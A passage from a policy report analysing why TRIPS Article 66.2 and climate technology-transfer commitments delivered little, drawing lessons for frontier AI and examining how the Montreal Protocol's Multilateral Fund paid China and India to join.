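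Watal and Caminero later found relevant programmes that nobody had reported, including investments by Finland's development finance company in several LDCs. Moon had assumed that any bias in the reports would be towards exaggeration, because governments had reason to list everything they could, but this was only partly right. The 22 per cent shows how relevant rich countries' reports were, but it is not a reliable measure of how much those countries did. It suggests that officials were collecting existing aid projects to fill a form.

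Moon returned to the subject in *Meaningful Technology Transfer to LDCs* (2011) and found little evidence that the article had produced significant incentives beyond business as usual. She also concluded that the reports did not work as monitoring, and proposed a body that would evaluate them as well as collect them.

### What governments have reported since

Reporting later improved in form. From 2008 the WTO's staff held a yearly workshop where LDC delegates could question donors, and in 2011 the LDCs proposed a standard table with columns for the target country, the budget and the results. By 2016 most donors largely followed that format.

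Watal and Caminero found that the Council received 239 reports from 2003 to 2016. It would have received 490 if every developed country and every EU member state had reported each year. But eight of the main donors, counting the EU as one, reported regularly. Most of the missing reports were from individual EU states, which could say that the EU's own programmes covered them. Iceland never reported.

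Some programmes fit the article well. A Swiss organisation that matched companies with partners abroad promoted mango processing in Burkina Faso and coffee processing in Zambia. Canada funded the transfer of gravity-flow water methods to a local technical organisation in Uganda. Others, such as the EU's support for elections in Zambia, do not fit it at all. Projects on the environment and water were the largest group in 2016. Intellectual property was also among the largest, mainly because Japan reported many training courses for officials.

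The same study counts how often each LDC appeared in the reports. Mozambique appeared most, with 135 mentions, but a project reported four years in a row counted four times. The study expresses regret that no LDC had ever told the Council whether a reported programme worked. A footnote says it is difficult to identify what, "if anything", developed countries were doing because of the article that they had not done before. It adds that, at worst, the article may only have made existing programmes more visible. The WTO staff who wrote the study took care not to judge any member's compliance, but this footnote is close to Moon's conclusion.

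In *Reflection on the implementation of Decision on Implementation of Article 66.2*, van Weelde, Wu and colleagues (2023) reviewed 708 programmes from the next round of reports, covering 2018 to 2020, and sorted them into seven fields. In a submission to a UN commission, the WTO (2023) put the total for the same years at more than 754, so counts differ even within one organisation. Either figure is more than twice Moon's 292 and covers three years instead of nine. But longer lists are not evidence of more technology transfer, and a count by field can't show how many programmes transferred any technology.

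The WTO also asked LDCs what they wanted, and 18 replied in 2021 and 2022. Their shared priorities were agriculture, the environment, health, and information and communication technology. The seven fields in the staff paper also include intellectual property, business and trade, and education, which were not among those priorities. The LDCs most valued joint research that rich governments pay for, which can teach scientists more than a seminar can.

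According to the WTO's *Annual Report on Notifications and Other Information Flows* (2026), only 13 members reported programmes in 2025, the fewest since reporting began in 2003. France and Sweden, which reported every year from 2003 to 2016, were not among them. Sweden was the country that once credited a programme to the article.

### The argument over incentives

The LDC Group's *Proposal on the Implementation of Article 66.2* (2018), submitted by Cambodia, asked that developed countries report only incentives for technology transfer to LDCs, and that the Council work out what "incentives to enterprises and institutions" means. It gave two examples. When a rich government pays for a project in an LDC, it could make technology transfer a condition of the contract, and it could pay royalties to companies that share what they know.

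The group also drew up a longer list that year, which the South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) reproduces. It includes tax exemptions for companies that transfer technology, insurance against investment risks, licences for government-owned inventions, and extra points in public tenders. For example, a French construction company bidding to build a French-funded bridge in Mali would score higher if it planned to train Malian engineers to design the next one. Companies can see what they would gain from each of these measures, but it is harder to see what they gain from a training course for patent officials.

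The LDC Group reports that some rich countries defend their record by saying they can't ensure transfer because private companies own the technology. Private ownership does explain why a government can't deliver a technology itself, but the government can still offer companies a tax break for doing so, and the article requires only the incentive.

Australia relied on another article of the agreement, which lets each country choose how to carry out its duties. But it had told the Council at an earlier meeting that funding enterprises was possibly one of the most effective ways to meet Article 66.2's aims. The EU argues that it runs many programmes by region and can't separate LDCs from their neighbours. That is often true of a regional research network, but donors can still say how much of the money went to LDCs. Japan maintains that teaching officials to protect patents makes companies more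 willing to bring technology. The training may have that effect in a country with an industry to invest in, but much less in one without.

The strongest part of the defence is the LDCs' own silence. In 2003 Bangladesh complained that the reports did not meet the basic requirements. The United States asked which part of its report fell short and offered to meet, but Bangladesh never answered. An LDC's few diplomats in Geneva must cover the whole WTO and several UN agencies, and most could not read hundreds of pages of reports a year, let alone inspect the projects. Even so, a donor that hears no criticism can claim to have complied.

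The question of what counts as an incentive is older than the 2018 proposal. In October 2000 the WTO's General Council, which runs the organisation between ministerial meetings, told the TRIPS Council to consider drawing up a list of suitable incentives. The LDCs had not produced one by the following April, and attention moved to medicines. In the latest version, the G-90, a coalition of African, Caribbean, Pacific and least developed countries, asks to discuss examples of how rich countries might keep a promise that is already binding. The sponsors describe the list as "non-binding" and "voluntary", and it would create no new duties. The General Council could not agree on it in December 2025, 25 years after its first instruction to the TRIPS Council.

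### Complaints and the missing review

A WTO member that believes another has broken the rules can take it to a dispute panel. No LDC had done this over Article 66.2 when Moon wrote in 2008, and ten years later Watal and Caminero could still cite no ruling on the article. A complaint would be expensive for an LDC and might offend its donors. It would probably also fail, since a panel would have to define every term the negotiators left open.

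Another route opened in 2026. Countries can sometimes bring a WTO complaint against a member that has broken no rule but has deprived them of a benefit they expected. Members had agreed not to bring such complaints under TRIPS, but that agreement lapsed on 30 March 2026, according to *TRIPS Council considers technology transfer, digitalization and non-violation complaints* (2026), a WTO staff note copied by SUFE, a Shanghai university. In theory, an LDC could now argue that it never received the technology it expected. But most developing countries wanted to keep the ban because they fear complaints against their own health policies.

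Article 71.1 also requires the Council to review the agreement itself, first when developing countries' transition period ended in 2000 and then every two years. Syam reports that the Council has never done so, although it should have held more than a dozen reviews by now. In 2000 the General Council decided that these reviews should address the agreement's effects on developing countries' trade and development.

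Bangladesh, Colombia, Egypt and India tried to start a review of the agreement in 2024, in time for its 30th anniversary. Developing countries wanted to study the agreement's effects on health, development and technology transfer. The EU, the United States, Japan and others wanted governments to describe how they applied the rules at home. Poorer countries suspected that this would become an inspection of their own patent laws. By November 2024 there was a draft that followed the narrower approach and did not mention Articles 7 and 8. Colombia was ready to accept it, but Brazil's ambassador said it was "unacceptable that we cannot mention the objectives and principles of the treaty".

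Members were still discussing how to proceed at their April 2026 meeting, where the LDCs brought up the G-90's list again. The Council discussed the list but did not adopt it. In July the EU (2026) told the General Council that it could support the LDC Group's draft decision on special treatment as a "useful foundation for continuing work in the TRIPS Council".

The WTO has had another forum for technology transfer since 2001, the Working Group on Trade and Transfer of Technology. The group has struggled to produce meaningful results because rich and poor members want different things from it, according to *Negotiating the WTOs WGTTT* (2024), another South Centre paper.

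### The exemption

The LDCs did much better with their first request, to be exempt from the rules. The agreement gave them until 2006 to apply most of its standards. The Council has since extended the deadline three times, to 2013, 2021 and 1 July 2034. A separate extension exempts them from the rules on medicines until 1 January 2033. The LDCs had wanted an exemption for as long as a country remained an LDC. Other members never agreed to this outright, but the extensions have come close to it.

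This concession has lasted because an LDC can use it without anyone's help, by going on without a patent law. No donor has to find money or persuade a company. To end it, other members would have had to refuse an extension openly, which is harder than submitting a thin report.

The exemption has brought in some technology. After India began to grant patents on medicines, an Indian company, Cipla, started making newer AIDS drugs in Uganda, where the exemption meant that patents need not block production. Another attraction was the Ugandan government's promise to buy the drugs. Watal and Caminero suggest that the transition period may be one of the main incentives for companies in developing countries to move technology to LDCs. India had no duty under Article 66.2 to encourage such transfers.

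Freedom to copy is of little use to a country without factories that can do the copying, and most LDCs have few. A country also loses the exemption when it leaves the UN's list of LDCs, and in 2024 more than a third of LDCs were on their way off it. These are generally the most industrialized LDCs, and so the best able to use the exemption.

### The pandemic test

In October 2020, before any Western COVID-19 vaccine had been approved, India and South Africa asked the WTO to suspend patents, trade secrets and some other rights on all products for fighting the disease. On 17 June 2022, 20 months later, ministers reached a much narrower decision that covers only vaccines. It confirms that a developing country's government can authorise a local manufacturer to make a patented vaccine without the owner's consent, which the treaty already allowed. It also clarifies that rules protecting clinical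 trial data need not block production.

The main new freedom was to export more. A factory working under such an authorisation must normally sell mostly at home, and the decision lifts that limit, so a plant in Senegal could supply its whole region. China, the developing country best able to use this freedom, had announced, according to the Japan Patent Office, that it would not. Ministers reaffirmed Article 66.2 at the same conference.

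Eligible countries can use the decision until 17 June 2027 and must tell the WTO if they do. None did in 2025, and no country appears to have made a dose under it in earlier years. Much of the reason is timing, since by mid-2022 the world had more vaccine than it could use. Aspen, a South African company with a licence to sell Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in Africa, had received no orders that spring.

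An earlier scheme, created in 2003, lets countries without drug factories import copies of patented medicines. It was available when vaccines were scarce, but its only known delivery was of AIDS drugs from Canada to Rwanda in 2008 and 2009. In 2021 Bolivia tried to use it to buy vaccine from Biolyse, a small Canadian manufacturer, but Canada never issued the required licence.

The World Health Organization tried a different approach. In June 2021 it announced a centre in South Africa that would learn to make mRNA vaccines, the type sold by Moderna and by Pfizer and BioNTech, and teach manufacturers in other developing countries. Moderna had promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents during the pandemic, which gave the centre some legal room, but none of the companies agreed to share its know-how. Afrigen, a small Cape Town company, and scientists at the University of the Witwatersrand instead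 worked from published information about Moderna's vaccine, and by February 2022 they had made a laboratory batch.

That was quick, and it showed that a capable team could reproduce the basic process without the original makers' help. Making large quantities of a vaccine that a regulator would approve took much longer. By 2025 the centre had trained staff from partners in 15 countries, including Bangladesh and Senegal, but had no licensed vaccine. By then few people wanted another COVID-19 vaccine, and the partners had turned to diseases such as tuberculosis, so the skills may prove more valuable than the original product.

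By comparison, AstraZeneca licensed its vaccine to the Serum Institute of India in 2020 and helped it with production. India authorised the Indian-made version in January 2021, and the Serum Institute had produced a billion doses by that November. This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of AstraZeneca's help, because the Serum Institute was already the world's largest vaccine maker by volume and the vaccine was a more conventional type. But the help clearly saved a great deal of time.

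South Africa is not an LDC, so no country owed it anything under Article 66.2. But the article did apply to how Germany dealt with its own companies. In 2020 the German government granted BioNTech up to €375 million to develop its vaccine, and it could have required the company to teach a manufacturer in an LDC, much as the LDC Group had proposed two years before. BioNTech began building a plant in Rwanda in 2022, which its own staff would run at first. By then Germany was also helping to fund the centre in Cape Town, where scientists were working out how to make a similar vaccine without BioNTech's help.

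## Why did these commitments deliver so little?

The climate convention's technology duty, the Green Climate Fund and Article 66.2 of the patent agreement have different rules and staff, yet all three have disappointed the countries that were supposed to benefit. Negotiators and researchers offer six explanations: private ownership of the technology, the lack of a measure or remedy, donors' budgets, weak skills and institutions in recipient countries, patents, and promises that nobody meant seriously. The cause matters for AI because each problem needs a different solution. A patent licence, for example, does little for a country that is short of engineers.

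### Private owners

Treaties bind governments, but companies own most of the technology. Perrone's 2022 South Centre brief, *Technology Transfer and Climate Change*, notes that international law gives companies no duty to transfer climate technology and that governments were not discussing one. The climate convention says only that other organisations "may also assist" with transfer.

Patents give a rough idea of how much technology governments could hand over themselves. According to United Nations figures in the South Centre's *Intellectual property and the green technology divide* (2026), private companies have filed more than two-thirds of green patents since 2000, and universities and public research institutes about 9 per cent. *Greening global value chains* likewise puts public bodies' average share of filings at under 10 per cent in most countries.

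Companies have good commercial reasons not to share their technology. A turbine maker earns money on every turbine it sells, but a customer that learns to build them may stop buying and become a competitor. Perrone cites research suggesting that companies can be less willing to transfer technology to a country that is good at absorbing it. Contracts can also limit what a buyer learns. In a background paper for the United Nations, Shashikant describes "turnkey" deals, in which the supplier delivers a finished plant, and contract terms that leave local firms little room to take the technology apart and learn from it.

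Governments have more power over private technology than this defence suggests. In October 2022 the United States banned exports of advanced chip technology to China, even though private companies owned it. Governments also pay for a good deal of research and can attach terms to the money, as Germany could have done with BioNTech. Forbidding a sale is admittedly easier than making a reluctant company teach well, because the quality of teaching is hard to inspect. Private ownership explains why transfer is hard and expensive to arrange, but not why governments spent so little on trying. It also has little bearing on the Green Climate Fund, because the donors promised money, which they control.

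### No measure and no remedy

Nobody can prove that a country broke a commitment if its compliance can't be measured. Rich countries reported 170 technology activities to the climate convention in 2013, 303 in 2017 and 391 in the following round (Yu, 2024, *Technology Transfer to Support Just Transitions Towards Sustainable Development in Developing Countries*). In their first reports under the Paris Agreement, they listed 1,483. They probably listed more of their help rather than almost quadrupling it in a few years.

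Recipients have not been precise either. *COP29* (Yang and Sattar, 2024) reviewed a selection of national climate plans and found that those of Belize, Botswana, Brazil and South Africa, among others, did not quantify the technology they needed. Palau was an exception, asking for 5 megawatts of solar power and another 10 to run its water sector. Albania and Indonesia asked for help in working out what they needed. But governments could have set a target if they had wanted one, since Yu reports that the convention's staff priced developing countries' technology action plans at $24.5 billion.

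A target with a number and a date might have helped. The $100 billion climate finance goal had both, and rich countries met it two years late even by the OECD's count. But their finance ministries probably would not have found that much money under a duty to take "all practicable steps".

The lack of a remedy is the more serious problem. Britain could halve a signed pledge to the Green Climate Fund without a penalty, even though the Fund knew exactly how much was missing. A WTO complaint over Article 66.2 is also a weak threat because the article is loosely worded.

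### Donors' budgets

Most parliaments vote on spending every year, so a new government can drop its predecessor's pledges, as the United States did with the Green Climate Fund. Before the 2025 climate conference, an opinion article in Gulf Times argued that rich countries were retreating from their financial pledges and should show good faith by sharing knowledge and patents instead. Sharing them would cost the aid budget less, though companies would expect compensation.

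Yet broken pledges can't explain most of the Fund's delays, since donors have paid in far more than projects have received. They also don't explain why Article 66.2 delivered so little, because some of the incentives that LDCs asked for, such as extra points in public tenders, would cost governments almost nothing.

Money that bypasses parliaments can be just as unreliable. Governments planned to finance the Adaptation Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, partly through a 2 per cent levy on credits from the Clean Development Mechanism. That income dried up when the price of credits collapsed. Donors' politics probably limited the size of the promises more than they slowed their delivery.

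### Absorptive capacity

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal popularised the term "absorptive capacity" in 1990 to describe a company's ability to recognise the value of new knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that companies build this ability largely by doing their own research. If the same is true of countries, a country that has never made anything similar will struggle to learn from a machine or a manual, however generous the supplier.

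Perrone cites a 2018 review by Julian Kirchherr and Frauke Urban, which found that about a third of low-carbon transfer projects succeeded, meaning that the recipient could run, maintain, copy and improve the technology. In another third, the recipient could operate the technology but not reproduce it, and the rest failed. The review relied on published research, which may over-represent large or unusual projects, but that alone is unlikely to explain a failure rate of a third.

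In 2007 David Ockwell and colleagues studied white LED lighting in India and concluded that owning the patents would have made little difference, because Indian companies lacked the technical capacity to manufacture the product. The main problem with a cleaner way of burning coal was that nobody knew whether it would work with India's low-quality coal. *Patents and clean energy*, a joint report by UNEP, the European Patent Office and the International Centre for Trade and Sustainable Development, summarises both cases.

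Jee, Hötte and colleagues interviewed 20 specialists in Bangladesh, India, Kenya and South Africa for *Making intellectual property rights work for climate technology transfer and innovation* (2024). Kenyan interviewees said foreign companies had less reason to fear copying in Kenya because few people there could reverse-engineer their products. The same lack of expertise made the products hard to adopt.

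In their technology needs assessments, least developed countries listed a financial obstacle for 87 per cent of the technologies they wanted and a technical one for 61 per cent, according to Yu. Ministries writing for donors have a reason to stress money, but financial and technical obstacles are hard to separate, since training engineers is expensive. The South Centre notes that the equipment, skills and infrastructure needed to use a technology may cost more than the licence.

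Weak capacity explains why technology often did not become established after it arrived, but it hardly excuses the donors. Rich countries had promised in the climate convention to support that capacity, and building it is also the stated aim of Article 66.2. Weak capacity also does not explain why donors sent so little teaching with the technology. SDG Action's *Is clean technology transfer an empty promise?* describes development projects that install low-carbon equipment but do not always include any sharing of knowledge.

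### Patents and licence terms

For developing countries, patents have been the most contentious explanation. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention in the country that granted it. The owner can charge a high price, refuse a licence, or sell one with conditions, such as a ban on exports. At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, developing countries asked for patent pools, in which several owners license their patents together, and for compulsory licences, which let a government authorise production without the owner's consent. Rich countries and business associations rejected both.

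The case against patents relies heavily on who owns them. According to the South Centre, high-income countries hold 79 per cent of green patents, China 19 per cent, and all other developing countries about 2 per cent. UN DESA, the United Nations' economic department, argues that patent protection delays access and raises prices, particularly in developing countries. But ownership figures do not show that the owners block access to the technology. Brazil accounts for 0.4 per cent of the world's wind patents, according to the Gulf Times article, but has the sixth-largest wind capacity. Patents did not stop Brazil from using turbines, though they may be more of an obstacle for a Brazilian company that wants to make them.

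Barton (2007), in *Intellectual Property and Access to Clean Energy Technologies in Developing Countries*, studied solar, wind and biofuel companies in Brazil, India and China and expected that patents would not be a major barrier. The basic designs had long been out of patent. Unlike a new drug, which may have no substitute, a solar panel competes with other panels and with every other source of electricity, so its patent holder can charge only a modest royalty. Barton did worry about newer solar and biofuel inventions, and about wind, where a few companies dominated the market.

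Few patents stood in the way of clean energy technology in the poorest countries. *Patents and clean energy* cites a study for the European Commission which found that inventors had filed only 0.1 per cent of 215,000 clean energy patents in the least developed countries between 1998 and 2008, or about 215 patents across several dozen countries. Anyone may copy an invention in a country where it has no patent, although they could not export the copies to countries where a patent was in force. In a 2006 summary of developing countries' reports to the climate convention, intellectual property came last on a list of 15 economic and market barriers.

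*Patents and clean energy* also includes a survey of 160 organisations that own clean energy technology. Few had licensed much to developing countries, and those that had dealt mostly with China, India, Brazil and Russia. On average they gave slightly more weight to a country's skills, science and market than to its patent protection, although the most active licensors put patent protection first. About 70 per cent said they would offer poorer countries easier terms, but that is easy to say in a survey, and only 30 per cent of the organisations approached had replied. The report calls for a survey of companies in developing countries that have tried to get licences.

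Jee and colleagues concluded from interviews that patents do little to help or hinder climate technology in the four countries they studied, and found no clear case for or against suspending them. A foreign entrepreneur in Bangladesh told them that weak enforcement would not keep companies away if the business case was strong enough. The sample was small and Germany's aid agency had commissioned the study, but the finding supports neither the German companies that want strong patents nor those who want patents suspended.

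Statistical studies disagree about whether patents hinder the transfer of climate technology. *The impact of intellectual property rights protection on low-carbon trade* (Dussaux, Dechezleprêtre and Glachant, 2022) tracked equipment sales and foreign investment among 140 countries from 2006 to 2015. It found that stronger patent protection increased transfer in six of eight fields, including solar, wind and cleaner vehicles. Outside the OECD, stronger protection sped up investment but had no significant effect on trade in equipment. *Intellectual property rights and the international transfer of climate change mitigating technologies* (Athreye, Kathuria and colleagues, 2023) found that stronger patent laws were associated with more transfer between 1995 and 2007, but that strict enforcement reduced transfer from 2008 to 2018. It concluded that patents have become a barrier for developing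 countries.

Economists can explain either result. Good protection makes a company more willing to sell in a country because nobody there will copy its product. It also removes competitors, so the company may sell less at a higher price, especially in a small market with few local alternatives. The studies also measure different things. Athreye and colleagues count the patents that inventors file abroad, assuming that companies file where they plan to sell. That count misses a company that ships solar panels to Kenya without filing a patent there, so the equipment and investment figures are probably a better guide to what arrived.

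The evidence varies by technology more than the negotiators' speeches suggest:

- In solar power, patents are a minor obstacle, because the basic designs are old and many companies compete.
- In wind power, the leading manufacturers were reluctant to license to future competitors. Joanna Lewis found in 2006 that companies in developing countries often had to buy designs from smaller firms, whose turbines were not necessarily worse but had a shorter record of operation.
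- In hybrid vehicles, a second study by Ockwell's group found in 2009 that patents held by companies such as Toyota and General Motors seemed to be slowing down Indian manufacturers.
- In medicines and genetically modified crops, patents matter much more, since a rival often cannot design around them.

Companies in several Asian countries also told researchers that they had abandoned talks because royalties were high, or had to buy unwanted equipment to get the technology. These problems are real, but they mostly affect middle-income countries with companies strong enough to compete.

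The two sides disagree less in their publications than in negotiations. Yu, writing for the Third World Network, calls the evidence contentious and accepts that the effect of patents may depend on the circumstances. WIPO, the UN agency that promotes intellectual property, takes the view that much of the evidence, "while not conclusive", suggests patents are not a barrier. These concessions are more believable because both organisations have a position to defend. In any case, a patent waiver would not have given the vaccine centre in Cape Town what it lacked, which was know-how that was never in a patent.

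### Promises made to close a deal

One explanation is that rich countries accepted technology transfer in 1992 and 1994 to get other countries to sign, and chose vague wording to commit themselves to nothing. The history supports this. From 1976 to 1985, governments negotiated a United Nations code of conduct on technology transfer, which developing countries wanted to cover dealings between companies in different countries. The talks ended without a code. In 1992 many of the same governments signed the climate convention, which placed no obligations on companies.

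They wrote firmer rules in other agreements when they wanted them. Perrone cites an OECD study that found that 58 per cent of the regional trade agreements signed between 2010 and 2018 prohibit governments from requiring technology transfer as a condition of investment. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, developing countries wanted financial commitments linked to the cost of patents, and rich countries resisted any mention of intellectual property.

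But it is hard to prove that governments never meant to keep these promises, because a sincere government would have signed the same words. Vague wording can also come from ignorance. In 1992 nobody had a reliable method for transferring an industry to a poor country, and Sharman (2021) argues in *Accelerating and Enhancing Inter-State Climate Technology Transfer* that disagreement about how to do it well is still holding governments back. Donors also put $24.7 billion into the Green Climate Fund, which they would not have done if they had never meant to pay. The suspicion of bad faith is most convincing for Article 66.2, which a rich country could satisfy without changing anything.

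### Solar manufacturing in China

China is the best available test of these explanations because it learned to make solar cells on a huge scale. By 2008 it was producing more than a third of the world's supply, according to *Innovation and international technology transfer* (de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, 2010). Its companies learned mainly by buying production machinery on a competitive world market and recruiting executives from the Chinese diaspora.

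Suntech, for a time the country's leading manufacturer, used both channels. Its founder, Zhengrong Shi, who had studied and worked in Australia, opened a 10-megawatt production line in 2002. *Revisiting the history books* credits two other Australians with much of its success. One, Ted Szpitalak, had spent years finding mostly second-hand equipment for the University of New South Wales and getting it to work, and the Chinese industry benefited from that experience. A week after Suntech's line opened, the German company SolarWorld opened a 30-megawatt line, a complete plant for which it reported spending €40 million.

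Chinese solar factories exported nearly everything they made, and Germany supported demand by guaranteeing high prices for solar electricity. Zhang and Gallagher (2016), in *Innovation and technology transfer through global value chains*, list foreign policies that created a market and the movement of skilled people among the main drivers. The factories also depended on investment by local governments. Nahm (2023) finds that the central government mostly reacted to what provinces and cities had done, and first stepped in to shape the domestic solar market in 2009.

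Very little of this transfer happened through treaties. The Climate Technology Centre opened in 2013, when China already dominated the solar industry. The Global Environment Facility did help pay for a World Bank project that subsidised about 400,000 small solar systems in rural western China between 2001 and 2008 and pushed suppliers to improve their quality. Those systems had a combined capacity of about 11 megawatts, well under 1 per cent of what Chinese factories produced in 2008 alone.

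The case suggests that absorptive capacity mattered more than patents, at least in solar power. China had engineers, suppliers and local officials with money to invest. Chad could have bought the same machines in 2002 but would have struggled to staff a factory or sell its output. The case also qualifies the argument about private owners. The machinery makers sold their technology willingly because selling machines was their business and a new solar company was a customer rather than a competitor.

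China's manufacturers now have know-how of their own to protect. They have moved some production to Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, but Dialogue Earth reports that these plants mostly do final assembly. The host countries get jobs and exports, but it is doubtful that they get much of the know-how.

### Which explanations fit

The three commitments differ in ways that help to separate the explanations.

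| | Technology Mechanism | Green Climate Fund | Article 66.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty | Developed countries as a group, under Article 4.5; none of them has to fund the Centre | No country until it signs a contribution agreement | Each developed WTO member, though members decide for themselves whether they are developed |
| What triggers it | A request from a developing country's national office | A proposal from an accredited institution, which the board must approve | Nothing; the duty is permanent |
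| How delivery is measured | Requests answered, countries reached and donors' own lists of activities | Money approved and paid out, plus results that the projects report | Donors' yearly reports on their own programmes |
| What follows a failure | Nothing, except that the Centre does less | No penalty for the donor; fewer new projects | A WTO case in theory, but no known ruling |

Two explanations fit all three commitments. Countries that fall short face no practical penalty, and weak local capacity limited what the poorest countries could ask for or use. They lacked staff to write proposals for the Fund, send requests to the Centre or read donors' reports at the WTO.

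Private ownership could explain why the Technology Mechanism and Article 66.2 delivered so little, but not why the Fund did. Donors' budgets are a much better explanation for the Fund and the Centre, which depend on voluntary contributions, than for Article 66.2. The suspicion that nobody meant to keep the promise is also more plausible for the Technology Mechanism and Article 66.2 than for the Fund. The lack of a measure explains little about the Fund, which publishes figures on nearly everything.

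Patents can explain weak delivery only under the climate duty, and only for some technologies in countries that already have an industry. They don't explain it under Article 66.2, because that article serves LDCs, which the patent agreement exempts from most of its rules until 2034. They don't explain it under the Fund either, because the Fund could pay for a licence if a project needed one. Developing countries have still spent much of their effort since 2009 on patents, the explanation that applies most narrowly, while rich countries have often cited a lack of capacity but put little money into building it.

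### What carries over to AI

Frontier AI is also privately owned. A few companies hold the best models and rely on secrecy more than on patents, so waiving AI patents would release very little. As with vaccines, much of the knowledge is tacit, held by skilled people who have never written it down. An engineer who has trained a large model knows which data to leave out and what to do when a run fails halfway. An open-weight model passes on little of this. People can use it, like a solar panel, without learning how to make one, although a good programmer can also adapt the model.

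The channels that served China's solar industry, buying machinery and hiring skilled people, are also narrower for AI. The machinery for AI is advanced chips, and the United States restricts their sale, so a buyer with money may still be unable to get them. Skilled people move mostly to the companies that have the chips and pay the highest salaries. Capacity is as scarce as it was for climate technology, and a government that can't write a proposal for the Green Climate Fund is unlikely to run a national computing programme without help.

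AI's rapid change makes all of this harder. Governments took 21 years to open the Climate Technology Centre. Even China needed about six years to get from Suntech's first line to a third of world solar cell production, and solar cells changed slowly enough that the skills workers learned in 2002 were still useful in 2008. A country that spent six years learning to train today's AI models would know how to make an obsolete product. Skills in adapting models to local languages, running them cheaply and judging the quality of their answers should stay useful for longer, and they take far less hardware to teach.

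## Has paying countries to join a treaty ever worked?

It has worked at least once. In June 1990, governments agreed in London to pay developing countries to give up the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. China and India had refused to join the treaty on these chemicals, the Montreal Protocol, unless rich countries covered the cost. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett finds that most environmental treaties hardly change what governments do, but he counts the Montreal Protocol among the few successes.

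A country can support a treaty by signing it, by complying with it, or by backing stricter rules later, when the first ones prove too weak. Signing may cost nothing if nobody checks whether the country complies, but complying usually costs money every year. Countries often do one of these without the others. A frontier AI safety regime would need all three, at least from countries with large data centres, because rules written for today's models will soon be out of date.

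### When joining pays

Suppose that complying with a treaty would cost a country C. Against this it can set S, its own gain from joining, and T, the side payment, multiplied by p, the chance that the payment arrives. It can also count X, the cost of staying out, such as lost trade. Joining is worthwhile if

S + pT + X ≥ C

Let C be 10, S be 2 and T be 20, and suppose that staying out costs nothing. Without the payment, joining would leave the country 8 worse off, so it will join only if 20p is at least 8, meaning that it puts the chance of being paid at 0.4 or more. If staying out costs 5, the gap shrinks to 3 and a chance of 0.15 is enough. Delay raises the chance required. A government that discounts future money at 10 per cent a year values a payment of 20 in five years' time at only 12.4, so if staying out costs nothing, p must be at least about 0.64.

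| Cost of staying out (X) | When the payment arrives | Lowest acceptable chance of payment (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At once | 0.40 |
| 5 | At once | 0.15 |
| 0 | After five years | 0.64 |
| 5 | After five years | 0.24 |

The numbers are invented and no cabinet makes this calculation, but the example shows how much a penalty for staying out can make up for a doubtful promise. The Green Climate Fund takes about 44 months from first outline to first payment, and a delay that long would by itself raise the required chance of payment from 0.4 to about 0.57.

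S is usually small because it covers only what a country gains from its own decision to join. If everyone else stopped damaging the ozone layer, Chad would be protected whether or not it joined. A country as large as China gains more from joining because its own emissions make a noticeable difference.

A payer has less reason to keep paying once a country has joined. The promise of money can win a country's signature, but once the country has signed and scrapped its old factories, it has little reason to rebuild them, so it will probably go on complying even if the money stops. A finance minister looking for savings will notice this. The recipient can also foresee it, and before signing it lowers its estimate of the chance that the payments will continue. A payer that cannot commit itself to keep paying may therefore lose a signature it was willing to pay for.

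Donors also have a reason to avoid paying through a common fund. In the formal model in *Funding global public goods* (Bayer and Urpelainen, 2013), a recipient can demand a much higher price from a pooled fund, because the fund's payments reflect the benefit to all donors. Each donor may therefore do better by bargaining alone, even if it badly wants the problem solved.

### Why China and India refused

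Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, two years after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The treaty covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and related chemicals used to fight fires. When it took effect in 1989, its only members were 29 states and the European Community, but according to Gilligan (2004) they accounted for 82 per cent of the world's CFC consumption.

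The original Montreal Protocol let developing countries join and wait ten years before making the required cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. It also mentioned subsidies and sharing research but set no amounts, and many developing countries saw this as little more than a promise, according to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010).

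China and India used few CFCs, but they had over a third of the world's people and wanted refrigerators. By 1989 China had 12 CFC factories and India had four. Forecasters expected growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil to double the world's 1986 level of CFC production, even if all four kept to the treaty's lenient terms. The treaty could therefore have failed even if it covered most of the world's CFC consumption in 1989.

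The two governments refused for somewhat different reasons. A spokesman for China's environment agency said that China would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but would go on making the chemicals because the call for modernisation was irresistible. In the formula, S was positive but smaller than C. Chinese exporters also wanted to keep their foreign customers, and the environment agency hoped to gain staff and influence by managing the change.

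India's objections were harder to meet with money. Its government argued that rich countries, with less than a quarter of the world's population, had used 88 per cent of the CFCs and should solve the problem themselves. It feared depending on foreign companies for substitutes that Indian companies could not make. Two-thirds of the businesses using the chemicals were small or informal, and officials did not know how to find them all. Some Indian critics called the treaty "green imperialism" and would have objected to the government taking foreign money for it.

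Other developing countries had joined without waiting for a fund. The scale of contributions that governments adopted in London lists 23 developing countries that already belonged and owed nothing, including Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia. Most had no CFC factories to close, and the ten-year grace period made joining easy. Brazil and Mexico had such factories but still joined, perhaps because they expected help later. Payment was therefore necessary to bring in two very important countries, but developing countries in general did not need it.

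### The London bargain

In June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol created the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' costs under the treaty. UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) set the Fund's initial budget at $160 million for three years, with up to $80 million more as other countries joined. Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers of ozone-depleting chemicals joined. Donors had in effect put a price on China and India joining. The first three-year budget reached the full $240 million.

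Each donor's share followed the United Nations' scale for membership dues, with a ceiling of 25 per cent. The United States owed $13.3 million a year and Iceland $18,829. Unlike a shortfall under the climate convention, a missing payment could therefore be traced to a specific country and amount. The text also required the contributions to be additional to other aid.

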